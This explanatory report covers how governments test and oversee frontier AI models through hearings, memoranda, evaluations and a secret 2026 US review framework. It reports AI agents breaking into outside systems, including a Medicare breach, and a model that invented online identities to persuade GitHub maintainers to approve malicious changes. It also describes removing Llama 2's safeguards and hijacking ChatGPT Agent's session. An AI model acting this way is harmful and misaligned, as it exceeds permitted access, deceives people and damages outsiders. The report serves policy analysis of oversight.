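The committee wrote to Albanese six days after the hearing. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. One senator was worried about interference after the government allegedly vetted the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

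On 10 November the government announced that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models and to report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce these requirements. About two weeks later, the committee published its final report with 46 recommendations, including deadlines for incident reports. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), another law firm's briefing, notes that none of the recommendations changes the law by itself.

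It is hard to say how much of this came from the testimony. The government described its plan as aligned with the committee's early advice, but the breach alone had created strong pressure to act. The government had also run its own review of AI-related cyber risks, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that it accepted all of the review's recommendations on the same day. The hearing probably made the plan harder to oppose, since two of the companies it would bind had publicly endorsed mandatory reporting. Without a scandal, parliamentary evidence can take much longer to have any effect. The Senate committee that questioned Meta reported in November 2024, but the Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026.

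### Facts, opinions and proposals

Altman's best-known appearance produced fewer facts than the Sydney hearing. He testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Senators learned that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to start in the next six months, which mattered because more than a thousand people had recently signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Most of the rest was policy proposals and opinion, including his fear that the industry could do great harm. Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, safety standards and independent audits. These proposals dominated the coverage, but the government learned from them what OpenAI said it wanted, not what its models could do.

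That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums behind closed doors. Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others attended the opening session on 13 September, alongside labour leaders and critics of the industry. Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. They were giving an opinion that committed them to little, since nobody had to say what kind of regulation they meant.

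Tristan Harris, a critic who runs the Center for Humane Technology, made the most specific factual claim of that session. He said his team had stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model for about $800 and obtained instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could find such information online. The exchange was useful for senators to witness, but the public knows of it only because people in the room talked to reporters. The organisers published many of the participants' written statements but no transcripts, so nobody can check exactly what either man said. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024.

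Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI could be a risk to all, the Associated Press reported. Outside briefers speak to the Council by invitation, and its members mostly respond with prepared statements, so a briefer faces much less questioning than a committee witness. The warning carries some weight because it comes from people who build the systems, but it is a judgement about the future that a government cannot verify. On the same day, New York time, Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach, a fact about one of OpenAI's own agents that the company had told his government two weeks earlier.

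### Prepared witnesses and rushed questions

Executives prepare for hearings with lawyers and communications staff, who can predict most of the questions from the news. The legislators questioning them have far less help. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed its own scientists, and few committee staff have trained or tested a large model. A member with five minutes and no technical adviser can ask whether a model is safe, but will struggle to judge the answer or to ask which tests were run with the safeguards switched off.

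Members also spend time on legitimate but broader topics, which let witnesses talk about AI in general instead of their own systems. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. According to WTOP News' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members raised worries ranging from AI pornography to the destruction of humanity, and one asked how to attract AI firms to congressional districts. In Sydney, Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, asked Kwon for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI.

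A witness who attends can still decline to answer. In the 2024 Australian inquiry, Amazon would not disclose how it used recordings from its Alexa devices to train AI. The committee complained in its final report of "disappointing avoidance" of its questions, as TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reported. The committee could have considered a summons, but using one against a large foreign company takes time and political will. Most committees drop the matter instead.

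Even vague testimony is useful because it creates a public record that anyone can compare with what the company does later. In 2023 Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. By June 2026 he was telling Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models, as Stanciuc noted. He had every right to change his mind, but because there is a transcript, people can ask him why he did. He also told the senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and in late 2024 he said in an interview that he had held a small stake indirectly through investment funds.

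Such a record is more useful when people outside the company can find out what the company did. Kwon's promise to notify governments early is fairly easy to test, because the next agency to receive a notice can compare its date with the date of the incident. Orr's promise to report within days is equally specific. But the transcript will not help if a company never reports an incident and the victim never notices it, which Kwon had agreed could have happened with Medicare.

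## How do voluntary partnerships give governments access to models?

Under a voluntary partnership, a developer lets government scientists test a model, often before its public release, whereas a committee can only question the company about it. The developer and the government usually set out their plans in a memorandum of understanding, which a court will not normally enforce. Britain has published several of these memoranda. The United States has announced its agreements without releasing the texts, so outsiders know them mainly from press releases.

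### The British memoranda

The British technology department signed memoranda with three developers in 2025. Only the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains a promise of access to models. The other two memoranda barely cover testing. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic continues its existing research with UK AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for cooperation on the same subjects, and this cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

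| | Anthropic (February 2025) | OpenAI (July 2025) | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI |
| Other information | Data on how people use Anthropic's models | A possible information-sharing programme | Exchanges on capabilities, the pace of progress, economic effects and security risks |
| Length | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
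| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | Personal data only |
| Publishing test results | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Withdrawal | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The memorandum sets no dates for "priority technical access", so the term could mean a month with an unreleased model or just a faster connection to one already on sale. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes the arrangement as a partnership for basic safety and security research. The company will share proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI and publish joint reports, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*. The joint reports should make some research public, but the memorandum does not commit either side to publishing the result of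 any particular test.

UK AISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic even though their memoranda don't mention access. It probably has separate terms with each company on matters such as who may see the results and what the testers may keep. All three memoranda allow for separate binding agreements, and confidentiality would be an obvious subject for one. Without seeing those terms, outsiders can't tell whether UK AISI could publish a damaging result over a developer's objection.

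The lack of a withdrawal clause matters less, because a company can leave anyway. A notice period would still have helped UK AISI, which has to plan its staff's time around the models it expects to receive.

The memoranda also cover business that has little to do with testing. OpenAI may help build computing infrastructure in Britain, and Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a version of the Gemini model for government departments. The Google DeepMind memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts. This precaution is sensible because the same department wants the companies' investment and runs the institute that tests their models.

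Microsoft partnered with AISI in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint research on how to test for dangerous capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how conversational AI treats users in sensitive situations. Microsoft and AISI appear to have published announcements but no memorandum.

### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and announced them in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and they would study together how to measure and reduce the risks, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) from the American National Standards Institute, a private body that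 coordinates technical standards.

Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that the institute had not released the agreements or told the public what sort of finding would call for action and what would happen if a company ignored one.

Much of that is still true of the agreements that the institute, by then called CAISI, announced on 5 May 2026. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were new. CAISI had renegotiated its older ones to fit the commerce secretary's directions and President Trump's AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. Officials would not say what they had renegotiated or which models they had tested, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Guvernul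 SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*.

According to the announcement, CAISI may test models before release, assess them again afterwards and carry out research with the developers. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and experts from several agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which focuses on AI and national security. A company that works with CAISI may therefore also be sharing its model with military or intelligence specialists, although the announcement doesn't name the agencies.

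CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how many models the government evaluated before launch. The total may include models that were already on sale, and a single model may account for several evaluations.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a plan to develop shared datasets and procedures for red-teaming with NIST. Much of the partnership is therefore research into how to test models. That research is useful, but a partnership does not necessarily give a government steady access to unreleased models.

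In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. That month, the administration emailed Meta to press it to submit its models, in a request meant to be confidential, according to a New York Times report cited by Guldogan (2026) in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Meta had launched its latest model, Muse Spark, in April. A spokesperson said "we hope to sign the agreement soon", according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. Neither Meta nor the centre appears to have announced an agreement since.

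### One evaluation from start to finish

Details differ between companies and between the two institutes, but an evaluation before release goes roughly like this:

1. The company offers a model and says when it hopes to release it. The government may be hearing of the model for the first time, but everything it learns here is something the company already knew. The company has also chosen which version to offer and how many days the testers will have.
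2. The two sides set up access. Typically the weights stay on the company's servers and the testers send prompts over a secure connection. For classified work the model may have to run on government machines instead. Testers learn little at this step beyond how the system is built.
3. The company may reduce or remove the safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Testers also need the version with its safeguards on, to see whether a determined user could get round them.
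4. The testers run their tasks. In cyber tests, the model tries to find flaws in software or break into a simulated network. In biological and chemical tests, it might answer questions about planning an experiment or working out why one failed, and specialists judge whether the answers would help someone build a weapon. The government can now learn things that the company doesn't know.
5. The testers tell the company what they found. The company now catches up, except where the findings are classified and its staff lack clearance. If the two sides discuss the results as they come in, the testers can follow up on anything odd, but this takes more of everybody's time.
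6. The company decides what to fix and whether to release the model. The government learns whether a fix works only if the company sends the model back for another test. No published agreement lets the testers delay a launch.

The fourth step yields new knowledge partly because governments have expertise that companies lack. Microsoft says in its announcement that the relevant national security expertise is unique to the two institutes and the agencies they work with. A company's chemists can judge whether an answer is correct, but they may not know which part of a weapons programme has hindered real attackers, and the people who do know usually can't tell the company.

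Testers can also compare models from different companies. OpenAI can't run Anthropic's unreleased models, but UK AISI can test both companies' models on the same tasks. It has used such results to track the whole field, and in May 2026 it reported that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. A ministry could use that trend to decide how quickly to strengthen its defences.

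The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and access, as AISI announced. Joint testing spares a company from setting up two separate tests, but both governments may miss the same problem if they rely on the same few days of access to the same version of a model.

### A simulated attack and a real flaw

Most results never become public, but a few have. In April 2026, UK AISI published its evaluation of the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected partners could use. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

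Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds in 3 of them could plausibly have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. But even a 30 percent rate would be alarming, because an attacker can try again. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 percent. Against a real company, the attempts would not be independent, since a failed one might alert the security staff. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result shows what the model could do to a poorly guarded system but is much weaker evidence of what it could do to a well-guarded one.

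Anthropic already knew that the model was unusually good at hacking, which was why it had restricted access. The British government gained a result from its own test, on a scale it could also use for other companies' models.

Government testing can also lead developers to fix security flaws. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic improved their security after evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's case involved ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two flaws that a skilled attacker could combine to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them.

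This is a clear case of a government finding flaws that a developer had missed. However, CAISI found them in the released product, after early access had helped it understand the system. The case therefore shows that the partnership made a product safer, but it does not show that testing before release stopped a dangerous launch. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5.5 to the American government for security testing before launch, but the public cannot tell whether the tests changed anything.

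Examples like this also reach the public because both sides are happy to publish them. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the lawyer Whittaker, highlights the "deep system access" that the developers provided for this work. A company that gave such access, received a serious warning and released its model anyway would have no reason to publicise it. The institutes could publish how many serious findings they made and how many of these the companies had fixed by launch, without revealing technical details.

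### Tests that reached real people

Removing a model's safeguards makes a test more informative but also more dangerous. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI disclosed the results of 122 cyber test runs on seven frontier models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised action on the open internet, according to Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took almost all of the 19 unauthorised actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, while running with its safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off.

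During testing by UK AISI, Mythos 5 invented online identities, contacted real people who maintain software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to persuade them to approve malicious changes. The testers had not told it to do any of this. A written questionnaire would probably not have uncovered this kind of behaviour, because nobody would have known to ask about it.

The same tests exposed outsiders to a risk they had not agreed to. Neither a developer nor a government institute can be sure in advance what an unsafeguarded model will do with an internet connection. Companies therefore have a fair reason to insist on strict conditions for access, even when those conditions slow the testers down. Testing institutes can also have incidents of their own to report.

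Ten of the 122 runs failed, or about 8 percent, but that is an average over seven models, and Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the failures. Calculating its failure rate would require the number of runs for each model.

### Reports as well as models

In June 2023, the UK government announced that three developers would give it early access to their models. Later that week, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that the government ask developers for more than models, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They doubted that early access would give ministers enough warning, because a model can only be tested once it exists.

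They suggested a voluntary pilot scheme in which developers would send the government a "training run report" on each of their largest or most general models. It would have two main parts:

- Capability evaluations. The company would describe what it expected the model to be used for, list every evaluation it had run, and give the results. The list would include tests for dangerous skills such as hacking, weapon design and self-copying. The company would also say who had carried out the tests and how extensive they were.
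- Computing power. The company would report the number of operations and the hours of chip time that training required, how many chips it used and of what type, how it connected them, where they were and who owned them.

Developers would file a first report before training began and fuller versions during training, before release and after it. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the early reports at least a month before training and a month before release. They had interviewed policy researchers, British officials and staff at leading developers before settling on this design, and they thought a policy manager and two technical experts could run it. The companies would do much of the work, but they would already have most of the figures because they have to budget for the chips they use in training.

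The two researchers saw early access as a useful addition to these reports but not a replacement. A report may contain results from tests that the government lacks the staff or skill to run. It also covers facts that nobody can learn by using a model, such as where the company trained it, and it can arrive before training has finished, when a government still has months to prepare.

Reports have the opposite weakness, because the government has to trust the company's own tests. A developer can choose easy tests, or stop testing once it gets a reassuring result. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that a duty to share bad results might discourage companies from running the tests that produce them, and suggested that officials commit in advance to how they would use the information. A government that had both the report and the model could repeat a few of the company's tests itself. If its results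 were much worse than the company's, it would have reason to distrust the rest of the report.

Britain has moved slightly towards the design in the GovAI proposal. The information-sharing programme in OpenAI's memorandum and the exchanges in Google DeepMind's could cover much of the information the pilot would have collected. But neither memorandum lists the items to be shared or sets a date for sharing them. The GovAI proposal included both, which would have made it possible to notice a missing report.

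### What testers cannot see

Testing a model reveals fairly little about the company that built it. Testers can measure how well the model writes code, but if the company already uses it in its own research, they can't see how many copies are running, what systems those copies can reach, or whether anyone checks what they do. The best evidence of whether AI is speeding up a company's research is in the company's internal records.

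Training plans are equally hard to infer. Officials cannot tell from today's model when the next training run will start or how much larger it will be. They might guess from chip purchases and data centre construction, but a company that rents its computing power could begin a run without any visible sign.

The most serious gap is that testing a model does not reveal incidents that have already happened. A thorough test of OpenAI's public models could have shown that something like the Medicare breach was possible, much as the British tests did in the summer of 2026, but Australia could not have learned from it that an internal agent had already got in. Meta itself disclosed in August that Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during an evaluation by a private testing firm. A test of the model would not have revealed this either.

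OpenAI found the Medicare breach in logs that no government tester had. None of the three published British memoranda includes a request for companies to report incidents.

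## How does the American pre-release framework of 2026 work, and who can see its results?

CAISI has a separate agreement with each of its partner companies, and each company decides which models to offer. In 2026 the White House added a common, voluntary procedure for the most capable models. A developer can ask the government whether a new model is powerful enough to need a review and, if it is, let government staff examine it before other outsiders get access. The executive order behind the procedure is public, but the framework with the detailed terms is not, so the public knows those terms mainly from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

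### From 90 days to 30

The first plan was about the government's own use of AI. At the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the risks of models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the office was also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use.

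By 19 May the plan covered new models in general. That day the office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, along with cloud providers, chipmakers, cybersecurity firms and banks. People familiar with the plan told The Information that developers would share their models with the government up to 90 days before public release. That is a long wait for a company that releases a new model every few months. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days instead, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

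Trump signed the order on 2 June with a limit of 30 days. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. BGR identifies two notable changes from that draft, the shorter period and the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The second change gave CAISI's parent department a formal role, though the order never mentions CAISI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step.

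Under the order, the 30 days run up to the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which might be banks or power companies that need time to protect their systems. News reports usually describe the period as running up to the public release instead. If the partners get a model on 1 September and the public gets it on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public release. The order does not cover the case of a developer that skips the partner stage.

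### The order's text and the sources' accounts

The signed order, published in the Federal Register, settles some questions about the procedure and leaves others to the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) is the fullest account of the framework, but it relies on unnamed sources and other outlets' reports. The table therefore separates evidence in the order from evidence in press reports.

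| Question | The signed order | Reports from unnamed sources, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those whose cyber skills pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk |
| Who decides whether a model qualifies? | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | No separate account |
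| Who tests? | The federal government; the order names no testing agency | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| When? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, with the model as close to launch-ready as possible |
| With what protection? | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure | A high-security environment, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
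| Who are the trusted partners? | The developer and the government choose them together | Unknown, including whether foreign governments qualify |
| Who sees the assessments? | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | No separate account |

The two descriptions of a covered model don't quite match. Under the order, only cyber skills count, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. "National security risk" could include that model, but Nolan's source said the briefing had not clearly defined that term or "state-of-the-art". Without a definition of "state-of-the-art", a company with the third- or fourth-best model would struggle to tell whether the framework applied to it, especially since a model that leads the field in June may be well behind by September.

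The reported limit on employees' access is also ambiguous. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's own staff would have restricted use of the model while the government examined it. That would be a major concession, because it would limit companies' internal use of unreleased models. But the order lists insider risk among the conditions on the government's access, so the limit could instead apply to government employees who might leak or steal the model. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which reading is right.

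Testers who receive a nearly finished model avoid examining a version that the company is about to change, but they may not see the model until the company's staff have used it for months. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents ran partly on an unreleased model. The order ties the government's access to a planned release, so a company could take part in the framework without sharing a model that it used only internally.

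### What a company gets for taking part

A participating developer can learn early whether the government considers its model covered. It also has a say in choosing the trusted partners and is promised protection for its secrets. The government may share its assessment of the model, which could reveal flaws the company missed.

The company gets no official approval to show to customers or a court. The order offers no safe harbour (protection from legal action for companies that follow the procedure), as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out. That organisation runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in the gap, but the order's text supports its point. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government.

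Taking part in the framework also would not protect a company from the government's other powers, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June.

Companies began cooperating before officials finished the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that the framework would probably mirror these reviews. The framework may therefore have done little to change the largest companies' practice.

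### Unclassified but unpublished

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been completed by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the administration would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and lets officials keep the threshold from the public, but it doesn't classify the framework.

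Companies went to Washington the next day for a briefing. Forlini's sources said Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended, while Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. These accounts may differ because the administration held more than one meeting that day. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plan to publish the framework's text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

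On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, requested the framework's complete text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). On 1 September it sued the cyber director's office, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments to obtain the text. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework rested on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). TechRadar reported that the group asked for an injunction only against withholding records that are not classified.

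The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the cyber director's office wrote to the group and said it would not produce key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the letter on 2 November. Three months after officials finished the framework, its text was still not public.

### The objection of smaller and open-source developers

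In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August conversations. The companies that commented on the draft therefore helped write terms that their competitors could not read.

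The worry is partly that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could lose sales because such models appear to fall outside the framework. A hospital choosing between a closed model that the government has reviewed and an open one that it has not may take the review as a mark of safety, even though the order provides for no such mark. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit their models, or what it would mean if they did.

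Staying outside the framework also has an advantage, because a company can release its model without waiting for anyone, which helps it catch up with the leaders. At least one smaller developer, Reflection AI, attended the briefing in May, and Nvidia, whose chief executive argues for open-source AI, had staff at the August meetings. The complaint is strongest about the text itself, since a company can't decide whether to opt in to terms it hasn't seen. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), by the head of a company that sells AI software to litigators, supports Protect Democracy's request for an injunction, so the demand comes from business as well as campaigners.

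Leaving out open weights also creates a security problem. US officials are very worried about Chinese open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are close behind the leading American models. The government can test these models once they are public, but by then everyone else has access to them too. A voluntary American procedure was never likely to persuade the Chinese developers to submit them before release.

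### The case for keeping it private

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its cyber tests, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which models were worth stealing. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the reviews mainly serve to give the government a head start on what is coming, including offensive cyber capabilities, and a government would want to keep that private anyway.

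The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, agrees that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker. But its critique, *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (in the version published by Homeland Security News Wire), objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. It also argues that a review is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, so it is of little use if nobody can read it.

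The two sides disagree about whether the framework exists to warn the government or to reassure the public. Secrecy would do little harm to a warning system, but it would defeat the purpose of reassuring the public. The order mostly supports the view that the framework is meant to warn the government, since it concentrates on cyber defence and contains no commitment to give the public a verdict.

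The security argument does not cover everything the White House has withheld. Publishing a list of participating companies, or the rules on how officials must protect a model, would not help anyone break into a computer. Officials can also publish some results safely. UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview, for example, show how capable the model was without showing how to copy its simulated attack.

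### The Accord of 29 September

In late September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems in a series of incidents, Trump invited technology executives to the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft already had an agreement with CAISI, so it had not avoided the government altogether.

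The text itself fills only one page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
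2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

All of this information stays within the company and its auditor. None of the Accord's four commitments requires a company to send the government a test result, an audit report or notice of an incident. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that governments might later turn the measures into law.

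The Accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms similarly. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, although Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

The Accord could still help governments indirectly, because audits and board reports create specific documents that officials could request. Before the Accord, a legislator might not have known whether anyone had examined a company's controls. Now the legislator can ask a signatory for the auditor's latest findings. The company may refuse, but it can't easily claim that none exist without admitting that it has broken its promise.

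### Why CAISSI's findings stopped appearing

Before the summer of 2026, the public could read some of the government's test results. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the weights.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report and described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. In a letter that month, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, linked the reported halt to the order, under which the NSA's director controls much of the assessment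 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November, the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The centre was still not publishing its research more than three months after 1 August, when the White House said the framework was complete. A pause would have been understandable while officials were implementing the order and designing a classified benchmark, because a public report might have revealed what the benchmark measured. No official has publicly given that reason, and it does little to explain why the pause continued after the framework was complete. It is especially weak for tests of models that anyone can download,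 since those results involve no secrets that a company has shared with the government.

Officials at the centre of the government can see the results, and presumably so can the agencies that take part in the reviews. The developer may see them too, since the order allows officials to share assessments "as appropriate". The order doesn't guarantee Congress access, so Congress would have to ask for the results, just as it asks the companies for information. The public sees them only if the government or the developer chooses to publish them, and a developer is more likely to publish a good result.

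### A small centre with a changing leadership

CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, to pay for staff, computing and security while it tests models from several of the world's richest companies. A small budget makes a centre more dependent on those companies for access and technical help, and less able to cope when staff leave.

Many people have left the centre, including its leaders. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the director of NIST has also been the centre's acting head.

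During the same months, the White House was gaining control of the centre. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, based on unnamed officials, that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

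In November, two former officials described to the AP an informal reporting line to a White House office. This may be the October plan in practice or a separate arrangement. Either way, it leaves little public record of who gave instructions and what they were.

Some critics fear political control. A White House that wants good relations with the AI industry could soften a finding about a favoured company, or delay it until after a launch. It could also treat a company it disliked more harshly. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

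Others think the move could help the centre. Senior officials may never read even an excellent report from a testing body deep inside the Commerce Department. If the centre's staff work with the officials who decide AI policy, a worrying result could reach the president's advisers before a launch, and the centre might find it easier to ask for money. The White House official's complaint about coordination fits this view, since a 30-day review leaves little time for a dispute between departments.

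Both could happen at once, because the White House could give the centre more influence over private decisions and less freedom to publish. By November the evidence somewhat favoured the critics, since the centre had stopped publishing and had no permanent director, and any increase in funding was still only hoped for. But nobody had produced an example of the White House changing or suppressing a finding, and outsiders would have trouble detecting one as long as the results stay private.

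## What protects information that a company gives voluntarily?

A developer that gives a government a test report loses control of that copy. Competitors could use it to learn how capable the next model will be. Someone suing the company could use it as evidence, a regulator could open a case based on it, and a newspaper could print it. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, expects companies to resist disclosing capabilities for competitive reasons and to hesitate to disclose incidents for fear of harming their reputations. It also proposes that one government body receive such information and pass it to the agencies that can use it, which makes sense for the government but creates more copies that the developer doesn't control.

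No single American law covers all these risks. A company's protection depends on what the document contains, which agency has it and who wants it.

### Freedom of information requests

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and any confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from outside the government. The law doesn't apply to Congress, so a journalist can't use it to get a company's letter from a senator's office, but the senator is free to publish the letter.

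For decades the main dispute was over the word "confidential". From 1974, courts generally asked whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington set a test that was easier to meet for voluntary submissions, in Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

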